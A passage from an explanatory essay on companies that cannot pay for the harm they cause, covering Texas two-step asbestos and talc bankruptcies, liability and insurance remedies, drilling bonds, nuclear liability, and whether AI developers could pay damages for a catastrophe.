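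The filing automatically stayed the lawsuits against DBMP. This stay normally protects only the bankrupt company, so the court added an injunction barring asbestos claimants from suing the new CertainTeed, its affiliates and the old company's distributors over the same products. DBMP proposes to end the case with a section 524(g) trust, which would permanently protect both companies. More than six years after the filing, the court has not approved a plan, though it has ordered mediation and set up a process for estimating what DBMP owes.

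### Did the split itself cheat creditors?

Texas law states that property passes in a divisional merger without any transfer. Taken literally, that would leave creditors with no transfer to undo. The bankruptcy judge in the DBMP case nevertheless recognized that creditors have a right to challenge the split, and he allowed the official committee of asbestos claimants to do so on behalf of the estate. In May 2024 he said the parties were still litigating whether the split and the bankruptcy filing had harmed creditors. Niemeyer's February 2026 opinion mentions continuing lawsuits within the bankruptcy but no decision on the challenge to the split.

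The funding agreement is DBMP's best defense. If the agreement is worth as much as the assets that went to the other company, DBMP has received fair value and is solvent. The committee's better argument may be about intent, because the law also prohibits transfers meant to delay creditors, even if they are eventually paid. Around the time of the filing, Saint-Gobain told investors to expect the case to take about five to eight years, with all asbestos litigation halted and the related costs suspended. That is unusually direct evidence that the company expected delay, although DBMP can reply that any Chapter 11 case halts lawsuits and that its purpose was to set up a trust.

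Even a complete victory might not make much more money available to claimants. If a court undid the split, they would have access to the new CertainTeed's assets, which the funding agreement already promises them. But they could then pursue those assets directly, and would have a stronger position in the negotiations.

### Different courts, different results

The results of the Texas two-step have varied widely across the country. Johnson & Johnson tried and failed three times to use bankruptcy to resolve claims that its talc powder caused cancer. Georgia-Pacific, a maker of building materials and paper, has kept the asbestos claims against it in bankruptcy since 2017.

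| Owner | Company holding the claims | Filed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia-Pacific | Bestwall | November 2017 | Fourth Circuit let the case continue; Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge in June 2026 |
| CertainTeed | DBMP | January 2020 | Fourth Circuit kept the stay in February 2026; claimants went to the Supreme Court |
| Johnson & Johnson | LTL Management | October 2021 | Third Circuit ordered dismissal in January 2023 |
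| Johnson & Johnson | LTL Management | April 2023 | Bankruptcy court dismissed in July 2023; Third Circuit affirmed in July 2024 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Red River Talc | September 2024 | Bankruptcy court rejected the plan in March 2025 |

Johnson & Johnson's first funding agreement gave LTL access to at least $61.5 billion. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which includes New Jersey, held that Chapter 11 is for companies in financial distress, and that LTL, with so much money available, was not in distress. A company that gives its new subsidiary too little money risks a ruling that the split was a fraudulent transfer, but after this decision, one that gives it enough may leave the subsidiary unable to use bankruptcy.

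LTL filed for bankruptcy again about two hours after its first case was dismissed. It had replaced its funding agreement, without a vote by the talc claimants, with a weaker one that provided roughly $30 billion and no longer had the parent company's full backing outside bankruptcy. The judge decided that LTL was still not in enough financial distress. The episode shows that related companies in other two-steps can also rewrite a funding agreement between themselves when it becomes inconvenient.

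In its third attempt, Johnson & Johnson divided the claims again and took some of them to Texas. It offered a settlement worth up to $10 billion and said most claimants supported it. The judge in Houston found serious faults in how lawyers had collected the votes. He also ruled that the plan released too many other parties from liability without proper consent, and releases without consent were by then forbidden under *Purdue*. Johnson & Johnson said it would go back to fighting the claims in ordinary courts.

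Georgia-Pacific and CertainTeed filed in western North Carolina, which is in the Fourth Circuit. There, a creditor who wants a court to dismiss a case for bad faith has to prove both that the company did not honestly mean to reorganize and that reorganizing would be futile. A rich company can easily survive that test because its wealth makes a successful plan likely. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit also rejected an argument that the courts had no jurisdiction over Bestwall's bankruptcy, according to *US Supreme Court Asked To Review Bestwall's Texas Two-Step* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Two related companies facing asbestos claims, Aldrich Pump and Murray Boiler, have cases pending in the same bankruptcy court.

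### What the Fourth Circuit decided about DBMP

Michael Herlihy sharpened saws in California from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s and breathed dust from blades that had cut CertainTeed's asbestos-cement pipe. His doctors diagnosed mesothelioma in March 2023, three years after DBMP filed for bankruptcy. Peter Bergrud, an Air Force veteran who had cut and drilled the same pipe on construction sites, died of the disease in 2019. In April 2024 Herlihy, his wife and Bergrud's estate asked the bankruptcy court to lift the stay for their two lawsuits only. They wanted juries to decide how much DBMP owed them, and said they would collect the money through the bankruptcy.

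The bankruptcy judge refused both requests. He had presided over several asbestos cases and noted that about a dozen law firms represent most of the claimants. He predicted that granting these two requests would bring tens of thousands more by the end of the summer, and that no reorganization could survive that many.

In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit voted two to one to uphold the refusal to lift the stay. Niemeyer wrote that bad faith can be a reason to lift a stay, but that the claimants would have to prove both dishonest purpose and futility, as they would to have the whole case dismissed. He found evidence of neither. DBMP faced 60,000 claims and expected more for decades, which is the kind of problem Congress wrote section 524(g) to solve. DBMP's ability to pay everyone was "irrelevant" to the argument about bad faith, because the section doesn't require a company to be insolvent.

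The majority said it was not deciding whether the Texas two-step is lawful or whether the Constitution allows Congress to open this kind of bankruptcy to solvent companies. It also did not decide whether DBMP had properly invoked section 524(g), because nobody had asked it to dismiss the bankruptcy.

In ABI's *Over Dissent Again, Fourth Circuit Allows Mass Tort Reorgs Without Financial Distress* (2026), law professor Ralph Brubaker said the court had "squarely held" that a two-step by a company able to pay is not a bad-faith filing. Brubaker, who advises lawyers for a party in another two-step case, reads the decision more broadly than the question the judges set out to decide. But he is probably right about its practical effect, because the same judges would apply the same two-part test to a request to dismiss the case, and they have already said that the company's wealth has no bearing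 on its good faith.

Judge Robert King dissented, arguing that the two-part test applies only when someone asks a court to end a bankruptcy, which Herlihy had not done. When a creditor asks only to lift the stay, the statute puts most of the burden of proof on the company. DBMP therefore had to show good faith, and King thought it had offered no evidence of it. He relied on the bankruptcy court's findings that CertainTeed was looking for a cheaper way to deal with the claims and had designed the plan to keep the rest of the business out of bankruptcy. He also thought the judge should have ruled on the two requests in front of him instead of on thousands that nobody had made.

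King's reading of the statute is the more natural one, since lifting a stay for two plaintiffs is a much smaller step than dismissing a bankruptcy. The majority's strongest argument is the practical one that if every claimant can make the same request, a judge who grants two of them has little basis for refusing the others.

### The Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has had two chances to settle the disagreement between the circuits. On June 1, 2026, it declined to hear the Bestwall claimants' challenge (Archer, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Challenge To 'Texas Two-Step' Ch. 11*). The Court turns down most petitions, usually without giving a reason, so the denial doesn't mean that the justices approve of the maneuver.

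The DBMP claimants asked the Fourth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Michael Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC*), and then received an extension until September 17 to petition the Supreme Court (U.S. Supreme Court, *Michael Herlihy, et al., Applicants v. DBMP, LLC*, 2026). In their petition, as Wittenberg (2026) describes it in *Asbestos Claimants Ask Justices To Take On 'Texas Two-Step'*, they ask whether a financially healthy corporation can use a two-step bankruptcy to spin off its tort liabilities. In October, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia backed the petition, arguing that the Fourth Circuit's ruling threatens the states' power to enforce their own laws (Sullivan, *State AGs Take Aim At 'Texas Two-Step' In Brief To Justices*, 2026). As of November 12, critics were still pressing the Court to step in (Law360, *4th Circ. 'Haven' Sets Up High Court Test On Texas Two-Step*).

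The petition could fail because of the majority's caution. The petition asks about the two-step as a whole, but the decision below concerned only a stay. The justices may therefore prefer to wait for a case in which a lower court has ruled on a request to dismiss.

### Is a two-step good or bad for victims?

Defenders argue that every asset available to pay claims before the split is still available through the funding agreement. In Niemeyer's words, the old and new CertainTeed "did not protect one single dollar from asbestos-related liability". Defenders also argue that a trust can pay claims with fewer lawyers. CertainTeed was spending at least a fifth of its asbestos budget on its own defense. The companies say that they have been settling baseless claims because a trial costs more, and that a trust would screen these out.

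The promise has no cap during the case, but a fixed sum would probably replace it at the end. The bankruptcy judge, who ruled for DBMP, acknowledged that the company would like a capped plan, as practically every asbestos debtor before it has, and would like to avoid punitive damages. If more people then fall ill than expected, the trust will cut its payments, as Manville's did, while the new CertainTeed keeps whatever it has earned in the meantime.

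Robert Lawless, another law professor, told ABI that the split matters even if the promise leaves the corporate group exactly as solvent as before. Claimants used to have a claim on a company with assets, he said, and now have a claim on a company with a promise, and "a promise to pay is not the same as the payment itself". They were never completely safe, since the old CertainTeed could have paid large dividends and left them short. But now they depend on DBMP to enforce a contract against a company with the same parent. While DBMP is in bankruptcy, a judge and the claimants' committee can watch how it does so. Outside bankruptcy, claimants might not notice a change to the contract until it was too late, as Johnson & Johnson's rewritten agreement suggests.

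Fairness to future victims is the main argument for section 524(g), because in ordinary courts whoever sues first gets paid first. The argument is strong for a company like Johns-Manville, but it is in some tension with the claim that CertainTeed can pay everyone, since future victims would then not need protection from present ones. The defenders' best reply is that nobody knows how rich a building-products company will be in twenty years, so it may be wise to collect the money while the company has it.

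Critics object most to the delay. The bankruptcy judge thought a trust might pay people faster than crowded state courts, where some asbestos cases had waited more than ten years, but only if the two sides cooperated, which they have not done. DBMP's case is nearly seven years old. Bestwall's was approaching nine years in June 2026, when claimants were asking for a trustee to take over the company, according to Law360's *Asbestos Spinoff Battles Bid For Trustee Takeover In Ch. 11*. Johns-Manville's bankruptcy took six years, even though its problem was far larger and it had no statute to follow.

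Many mesothelioma victims will die before a trust pays anyone. *The asbestos Texas two-step* (Weston, 2026) describes terminal cancer patients still trying to get their cases heard in court. DBMP has agreed that people with pending claims will not lose any damages if they die while waiting, which helps their families in states where they would otherwise receive less.

Delay also helps CertainTeed in bargaining, because dying claimants often can't wait as long as the company can. If the claims would otherwise have gone on costing what they did before 2020, CertainTeed has kept more than $600 million since the filing, before subtracting the costs of the bankruptcy. The vote on the trust gives claimants some power, because DBMP needs the approval of 75 percent of those who vote. The bankruptcy judge recalled two other asbestos cases in which claimants opposed the company's plan until it struck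 a deal with their committee, and then voted for it almost unanimously. But voting no also makes claimants wait longer, and the delay costs the company little.

In the ordinary courts, claimants could also refuse an offer and go to trial. Few asbestos cases reach a jury, but the possibility of a large verdict influences what a company will pay to settle. Under the stay, DBMP doesn't face that risk.

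### Can a company that pays in full still take too little care?

DBMP has acknowledged that it can pay its asbestos creditors in full. As long as the funding agreement holds, it is therefore not judgment-proof, even if it owns few assets itself, and Shavell's explanation of why poor firms are careless does not apply to it. A two-step can still weaken deterrence by making liability cheaper for a firm that can pay.

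The plant example illustrates how much delay could matter. A firm with $100 million takes high care as long as an accident would cost it more than about $67 million. Suppose it can put off paying a $100 million bill for nine years, about as long as Bestwall's case has lasted, without owing interest. At a rate of 5 percent, the bill costs it about $64 million in today's money, and the firm drops to moderate care. (After an eight-year delay, the bill would cost $68 million, and the firm would still take high care.) The delay begins after the victims have been hurt, so they lose what the company gains by paying later. A settlement at a discount would have the same effect, as would escaping punitive damages that made up for cases in which the company wasn't caught.

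Some savings do not weaken deterrence, however. If a trust pays victims the same amounts just as soon and spends less on lawyers, the company still pays for all the harm it did. The same is true if the company stops paying people whom its products never injured. The dispute over the two-step is therefore partly about whether CertainTeed was paying too much before 2019 or is trying to pay too little now. The process for estimating DBMP's liability may eventually help settle that question.

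The effect on care also depends on whether managers can count on the two-step in advance. CertainTeed stopped selling asbestos products in the 1990s, long before anyone had used a Texas split in this way, so the two-step can't have influenced how it made its pipe. The maker of a new chemical or medical device can't rely on the same route today, because Section 524(g) covers only asbestos, and since *Purdue* a company has needed the claimants' consent to protect its healthy affiliates from other kinds of claims. A manager deciding now how carefully to test a product would be taking a considerable gamble by assuming that a two-step will be available when the lawsuits come.

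## Remedies for firms that cannot pay, and how they have worked

Recovering money after people have been hurt, as Tronox's creditors did, makes a factory safer only if its owners expect it beforehand. Most remedies that economists have proposed, and that legislators have sometimes tried, therefore take effect before an accident. They usually put the money of another party, such as an insurer, parent company or lender, at risk along with the firm's own.

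### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

The simplest rule bars a firm from a dangerous activity unless its assets are worth at least a set amount. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such a rule works mainly by excluding firms with too few assets. In the plant example, a firm with $50 million takes moderate care whether or not the law requires it to have $40 million. But the rule excludes the poorest firms, which would take the least care and are the most likely to run plants that should not run at all.

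A minimum asset requirement also excludes some poor firms whose work is worth more than the harm it does. Shavell proved that the best requirement is therefore always lower than the harm a firm could cause. A firm that could pay for 99 percent of the harm behaves almost as well as one that could pay for all of it, so excluding it prevents very little harm and may deprive society of a useful business. In his model, a requirement is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care.

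Compulsory insurance can let poor firms take part in a risky activity and still make them pay for the risk. In an example of Shavell's, with the amounts read as millions of dollars, an activity has a 10 percent chance of doing $100 million of harm, however careful firms are. Two-thirds of the firms would gain $5 million from it and the rest $15 million. Only the second group should take part, because the expected harm is $10 million.

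Without any rule, a firm with less than $50 million expects to lose less than $5 million, so even the low-gain firms go ahead. Requiring firms to have at least $50 million stops them, but it also shuts out poorer firms that would gain $15 million. If every firm must instead be able to pay for the full harm, using insurance to cover any shortfall, taking part costs each firm $10 million on average. The low-gain firms then drop out, and a high-gain firm needs only enough money for the premium.

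Insurance improves care only if the insurer can observe how much care the firm takes. Suppose the plant owner with $15 million has to insure against the full $100 million. A fair premium is $10 million a year with no care and $2 million with high care, so spending $3 million on high care saves $8 million in premiums. But if the insurer can't tell the difference, it charges the same premium either way, and the owner saves nothing on premiums by taking care.

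Insurance can make a poor firm less careful than it would be without insurance. An uninsured firm with $21 million takes moderate care, because such care is worthwhile once a firm has $20 million to lose. After paying a $4 million premium, the firm has only $17 million left to lose, so it stops taking care. Shavell concluded that compulsory insurance may be worse than a minimum asset rule when insurers cannot observe how much care firms take.

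The injurers Shavell analyzed are individuals, some of whom cannot afford the insurance premium even though the activity is worth it to them. A firm can borrow against its expected profits, so he thought full compulsory insurance would be desirable for firms when insurers can observe how careful they are. He made an exception for firms that endanger only their own customers. Informed customers already give such a firm a reason to be careful, so a financial requirement tends to do more harm than good.

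The exception is much weaker when customers can judge neither the product nor the company's finances, as with Real Water. Insurance would have helped there if the insurer had inspected the tanks. Otherwise, it would mainly have provided money for the victims. Shavell was skeptical of compensation as a purpose on its own, because a survey he cites found that victims received only 42 percent of what defendants paid out.

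### Texas drillers and their bonds

An oil or gas well that has stopped producing has to be plugged with cement, or it can leak brine and methane and contaminate groundwater. If the company goes bankrupt first, the job falls to the state, and the well is called an orphan. In June 2001 the Texas legislature required every driller, thousands of firms in all, to post a bond, which is a promise by an insurer or a bank to pay the state if the driller doesn't. Bond issuers charge more, or refuse, when a company is financially weak or has a poor safety record, and according to the American Economic Association, the price in Texas depended on both.

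Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared the output of companies that already had bonds with that of companies that did not need them yet, in the same month and at the same oil price. He could do this because the law took effect company by company. The state had assigned each company a month for renewing its license, and a company needed the bond at its first renewal between March 2002 and February 2003.

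The table gives the main results, as Boomhower reports them in the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of drillers leaving the industry that year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80 percent of firms | Down 5 percent |
| Orphan wells per lease, among firms that left | Down 65 percent |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | Down 25 percent |
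| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69 percent |

Most of the companies that left were tiny. The smallest fifth of Texas drillers each took in less than about $27,000 a year. In the year the bond requirement took effect, 28 percent of that group left, up from 16.5 percent the year before. The rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7 percent.

Most of their wells stayed open. The smaller 60 percent of firms transferred 15.6 percent of their leases to other operators that year, compared with the usual 9 percent, and the rate more than tripled among the most productive of these leases. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. The lost production was mainly expensive, and its social cost may have exceeded its value.

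Shavell's theory predicts these results, and the evidence for the exits and the fall in output is unusually good. License renewals in other years had no measurable effect on small firms' output, and drillers in neighboring Louisiana did not leave in unusual numbers when Texas drillers did. The environmental results are less certain because violations and blowouts are measured from June 2001, when the law passed, and other changes in Texas around then could have contributed. Boomhower checked the other rules the state regulator adopted in those two years and found them mostly procedural. With Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts is smaller, at 51 percent.

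The figures also combine two effects, since some small drillers became more careful and some of the worst left. The difference hardly matters to people living near the wells, but it does to anyone designing a similar rule for an industry where no better firms are ready to take over the work.

Bonds can also drive out firms that should stay. The issuer charges for investigating each driller, so a bond costs more than the expected damage, and a small company whose wells are worth running may be unable to afford one. The study does not count how many of the firms that left were of this kind.

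### Bonds that don't cover the bill

The Texas law did not end the problem, because the bonds are small. A company with ten wells or fewer can cover them all with a single $25,000 bond. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 per well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that bonds had covered only one-sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015, and that the state expected to pay $303 million to clean up some 6,000 abandoned wells. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, compared thirteen other states and found that eleven required bonds too small for the average orphan well.

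These small bonds could have such large effects because $25,000 is about a year's revenue for the smallest drillers, and to get a bond they had to satisfy an issuer who could lose money on them. A low requirement can therefore drive out the weakest firms and still leave the remaining ones far short of what they may owe. Ho recommended basing bond amounts on factors that affect the cost of plugging a well, such as its depth and distance from groundwater.

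Companies can also pass on the obligation to plug a well by selling the well. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed wells in four states, including Texas. Low-revenue wells changed hands often and tended to go to companies with less revenue. After a sale, the wells produced about as much as before but were less likely to be plugged. One would expect production to rise if the buyers were simply better at running old wells, so it looks more like sellers were passing the obligation to companies that may never meet it. But sellers may also have picked out wells that nobody was going to plug soon. By May 2025, a Texas bill to put more of the responsibility for inactive wells on oil companies was waiting for the governor's signature, according to Marketplace's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells* (2025).

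### Making the owners pay

In theory, piercing the corporate veil fully solves the problem of a parent splitting a business into small subsidiaries, and pollution did rise after the *Bestfoods* decision made parents harder to hold liable. In practice, courts pierce the veil sparingly. They generally look for abuse, such as owners treating the company's bank account as their own, and a lack of assets is seldom enough by itself.

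In the classic American case, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had split his fleet among ten corporations with two cabs each, and each cab carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the state required. One of the cabs hit a pedestrian. New York's highest court refused to hold the owner personally liable on those facts, reasoning that if the required insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it.

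Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) found that courts had pierced the veil in 40 percent of about 1,600 reported decisions. They had done so in only 31 percent of the injury cases, and never against the shareholders of a publicly traded company. The sample includes only cases that somebody thought worth litigating, so the rate for all victims of insolvent companies must be much lower.

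Hansmann and Kraakman proposed replacing this uncertain remedy with a general rule that shareholders would owe injured people whatever the company could not pay, in proportion to their shares. If a company with $15 million did $100 million of harm, its shareholders would owe the remaining $85 million. Someone with 1 percent of the shares would owe $850,000, and someone with 0.001 percent would owe $850. Lenders and suppliers, who can protect themselves by contract, would still have no claim on the shareholders.

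The proposal would remove the gain from splitting a company. Hansmann and Kraakman also use a taxi fleet as their example. Under limited liability, each cab added to a company is another asset that victims of its other cabs can seize, so owners gain by keeping each company small. If the owner were liable for accidents involving any of the cabs, dividing them among companies would not reduce that liability.

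Making shareholders personally liable does less when they have few savings, because they can go bankrupt and the limit on liability only moves from the company to the person. Hansmann and Kraakman conceded this, and added that individuals might rearrange their property to keep it out of claimants' reach. They replied that any personal wealth beyond the investment still improves the owner's incentives. The objection is weakest when the sole shareholder is a large parent company.

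Collecting from the shareholders of a public company is difficult, because suing ten thousand people for a few thousand dollars each could cost more than it brings in. Until the 1930s, the shareholders of a failed American national bank could owe up to the face value of their shares. Macey and Miller's *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders* (1992) found that receivers collected roughly half of what they assessed, but those shareholders were mostly local, and the amount each could owe had a fixed limit.

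The harder objection is that rich shareholders would sell to people with nothing to lose before a court gave judgment, if liability fell on whoever held the shares at that point. Hansmann and Kraakman would impose liability earlier, on those who hold shares when victims file their claims or when managers learn that claims are very likely. Joseph Grundfest replied in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992) that investors would get around this rule too. Shares in dangerous companies would end up with investors whom American courts can't reach, while everyone else bought financial contracts that paid the same returns without the liability.

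Such arrangements would cost something, and a company might find it cheaper to insure or take more care. But nobody knows how much share ownership would shift. California once had proportional shareholder liability but gave it up in 1931, long before such contracts were common. Hansmann and Kraakman claimed only that defenders of limited liability now carry the burden of proof. The case for their rule is much stronger for parents and their subsidiaries, where there is one shareholder to sue and the shares aren't traded, than for companies with thousands of owners.

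### Lenders, and who comes first in bankruptcy

Owners can also protect assets by borrowing against them, because secured lenders are paid before victims in bankruptcy. One remedy is to pay victims first. Hansmann and Kraakman noted that borrowing would then no longer affect an owner's incentives, because lenders would charge for the risk of losing their money to victims. But they assumed the owner was rich enough to do without the loan.

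Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, studied an owner who needs to borrow and a lender who can't observe how careful the owner is. They found that paying victims first can make accidents more likely. Suppose a plant is worth $100 million, and the owner puts in half and borrows the other half. There is a 10 percent chance of an accident that does $150 million of harm. Ignoring interest, the terms of the loan depend on who comes first:

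| Rule | What the lender must charge | What the owner can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Secured lender paid first | $50.0 million | $50.0 million |
| Victims paid first | $55.6 million | $44.4 million |
| Victims paid first, and lender owes them the rest | $61.1 million | $38.9 million |

A secured lender gets the $50 million back even after an accident, so it lends cheaply and the owner has a lot to lose. If victims are paid first, an accident leaves the lender with nothing, so it must charge more in the nine cases out of ten that go well. The owner then keeps less when nothing goes wrong and has less reason to prevent an accident. Lender liability, which makes lenders pay the rest of the damages, raises the charge again and weakens the incentive further. An insurance premium also weakens it when the insurer can't observe how much care the owner takes.

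The drawback of secured debt is that the owner borrows too much. If secured lenders always come first, the owner can borrow $90 million against the plant and take $40 million out of the business. The lender still runs no risk, but after an accident the victims get $10 million instead of $50 million. The owner gains $4 million on average (10 percent of $40 million) and now has only $10 million at stake.

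Che and Spier propose giving secured lenders priority over victims only up to a limit. In this example, the first $50 million of debt would be paid before the victims' claims and any further debt after them. The loan the business needs stays cheap, but borrowing another $40 million no longer benefits the owner, because the lender would lose all of it in an accident and would therefore require $44.4 million in repayment. Che and Spier found that this rule does better than either full priority for victims or lender liability.

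To apply it, lawmakers would have to know roughly how much a business needs to borrow, which differs between a shipping line and a software firm. The result also depends on lenders being unable to observe how much care borrowers take. The stricter waste conditions that many lenders added after *Apex Oil* suggest that at least some lenders can monitor their borrowers, and where they can, the case against paying victims first is weaker than in the model.

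### Joint and several liability

When several firms contribute to one injury and one of them can't pay, the liability rule determines who bears its share. Under joint and several liability, as in the asbestos cases, the solvent firms bear it. Under proportional liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the victims bear the insolvent firm's. Marchand (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes*, cites a survey from that year in which 8 states kept the traditional rule of joint and several liability, 14 had proportional liability and 28 had a rule in between.

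In *Burlington Northern* (2009), a Superfund case that Marchand describes, a chemical distributor had spilled pesticides on its site and gone bankrupt. The EPA sought payment from two railroads that owned part of the land. The Supreme Court accepted a calculation that made the railroads responsible for 9 percent of the cost, which left the government to pay the rest. Companies asked for a similar division in seven later cases, and the courts refused every time.

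Supporters of joint liability usually argue that it gives a solvent firm a reason to choose its partners carefully and monitor them, much as Brooks's oil companies had reason to worry about their contractors. Opponents say it punishes whoever has money, however small their fault, and lets insolvent firms ignore their liability.

Marchand also gives a less obvious argument against joint liability, taken from the economists Carvell, Currie and MacLeod. Suppose a court could blame a rich manufacturer for 40 percent of a $10 million loss and its penniless contractor for 60 percent. Under joint liability, the manufacturer pays $10 million whether or not the contractor is in court, so it has no reason to bring the contractor in. Under proportional liability, proving the contractor's fault cuts the manufacturer's bill to $4 million. Poor firms should then face lawsuits more often and take more care.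 Carvell and colleagues found that deaths from accidental injuries fell in states that had limited joint liability.

Marchand looked for the same effect in pollution. He compared reported toxic chemical releases per facility in 49 states between 1991 and 2012, before and after each state changed its liability rules. Releases were significantly lower after states limited joint liability, but they were higher after states capped punitive damages, which fits Alberini and Austin's finding that strict-liability states with punitive damages had fewer acid spills.

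The first result only weakly supports the theory about poor firms. The federal inventory Marchand used covers only facilities with at least ten full-time employees, so it leaves out many of the firms most likely to be judgment-proof, and it does not show the size of the firms it includes. States also choose their laws, and many changed several at once. The theory also has a gap, because a contractor with nothing to lose is not harmed by lawsuits, however many it faces. The theory works best for a firm or a doctor with some money or a reputation to protect.

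### Nuclear power

American nuclear law combines compulsory insurance with a kind of shared liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not cover an unlimited loss. Congress has renewed the act several times, most recently in 2024, to run until 2065.

The money comes in two layers. Since January 2024 the operator of each large reactor site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly installments of at most about $25 million. With some 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. Nobody has to pay beyond that total, though Congress has promised to consider further help for the victims. The worst American accident so far,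 at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, so reactor owners have never had to contribute to the second layer.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends the cap while recommending a similar system for AI developers. He argues that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, so a cap set well above what the company owns, combined with compulsory insurance, gives victims more than unlimited liability would. Without a cap, he says, the premiums would be prohibitive. He adds that a cap much higher than, say, $200 billion for AI developers would probably reduce their activity without making them more careful.

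The system gives an individual owner a weak incentive to prevent accidents. After a major accident, the company responsible owes the second layer the same $166 million per reactor as a company that did nothing wrong, and its competitors pay most of the bill. It does lose its own reactor, which may be worth billions. Sharing the bill also gives every owner a stake in the others' safety.

The utilities acted on that interest after Three Mile Island by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what it learns. Their own mutual insurer requires its members to belong to the institute. Trout recounts that when one plant's managers ignored the institute's warnings, it took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. The pool that sells the liability insurance also sends specialized engineers to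 inspect plants and passes their recommendations to the operators.

Trout expects insurers to make this effort where a single pool covers everyone. In an ordinary market, an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals, and one that makes demands of its customers may lose them. A pool selling compulsory insurance has neither problem. But the evidence that this arrangement made reactors safer is thin. Some scholars who studied the institute admire it, but the federal regulator also tightened its own rules after 1979, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

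The main objection to the Price-Anderson cap is that it is a subsidy. Victims or taxpayers bear any costs above the cap, so reactor owners don't pay for the whole risk and nuclear power looks cheaper than it is. Japan has put the cost of compensation and decontamination after the 2011 Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion, several times what Price-Anderson would provide. The Congressional Budget Office (2008), in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, estimated that the subsidy was less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new reactor. That estimate depends on the probability of an accident large enough to exceed the cap, and the United States has never had one.

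The Price-Anderson cap itself takes little from victims, because without it a reactor owner would still escape most of a $100 billion bill by going bankrupt. But that comparison assumes a company with no insurance requirement, and Congress could have required more insurance than it did.

### Safety regulation

A regulator can require a precaution before anyone is hurt, regardless of the firm's assets. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell gave two main reasons for preferring regulation to lawsuits: injurers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and they may never be sued. His reasons for preferring lawsuits were that firms know more about their own risks than regulators do, and that regulation is expensive to run because regulators have to check everyone, while courts deal only with the accidents that happen.

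Regulators that rely on fines also face the judgment-proof problem. In the plant example, the company with $15 million saves $1.8 million a year by ignoring a rule that requires high care. It can't pay a fine of more than $15 million, so fines make compliance worthwhile only if inspectors have at least a 12 percent chance of catching it each year. Life Sciences, the Kepone maker, never paid the $3.8 million it owed. Penalties that don't depend on money work better, such as withdrawing a license, closing the plant or prosecuting its managers.

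The more serious limit on direct regulation is regulators' lack of knowledge. Shavell left regulation out of his 2005 model by assuming that the state can't observe how much care a firm takes, though an insurer might. In the 1980s, regulators knew little about C8 beyond what DuPont chose to tell them. A company usually understands the dangers of a new product before officials do, and a written standard may leave out the most important precaution. Legislators also tend to exempt small firms from costly rules, although these are often the firms that liability deters least.

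Regulation and financial requirements therefore work better together than either does alone. Texas already had rules against polluting water, but small drillers broke them. Boomhower found that their violations per lease fell by about a third after the legislature voted in 2001 to require them to have a third party guarantee their debts.

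## Whether AI developers could pay for a catastrophe

In October 2026, before selling shares to the public, the AI developer Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*. In it, the company warned that a catastrophic accident involving AI might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Suppose such an accident has happened and a court has found the developer liable. This is a big assumption, since a lawsuit over an AI system could fail for many reasons. Could the developer pay, and would the prospect of paying have made it more careful?

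### Could they pay $20 billion?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether the developers of the most advanced AI systems could pay about $20 billion in damages. That figure is roughly the most insurance any one company can buy, not an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, but a company can combine several.

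Using figures from mid-2025, he thought it extremely unlikely that $20 billion would be too much for Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, each of which had assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere would plausibly go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might raise the money from investors if the disaster didn't scare them off.

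Trout considered xAI financially safer than the other startups, partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest man, backs it. But limited liability protects Musk like any other shareholder. His fortune would help victims only if he chose to rescue the company or a court pierced the corporate veil.

Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay is not the main reason AI developers may take too little care. He now gives more weight to the race for customers, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that rivals benefit from any safety research a company pays for. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, and it may prove too much, since an executive who doesn't care about $80 billion would not respond much to liability even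 at a company that could pay.

As evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their safety tests or ran them only after releasing a model. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to get higher priority. But Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to its prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). None of this evidence shows how much of developers' behavior is due to the race between them and how much is due to their limited assets.

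### Anthropic's cash and commitments

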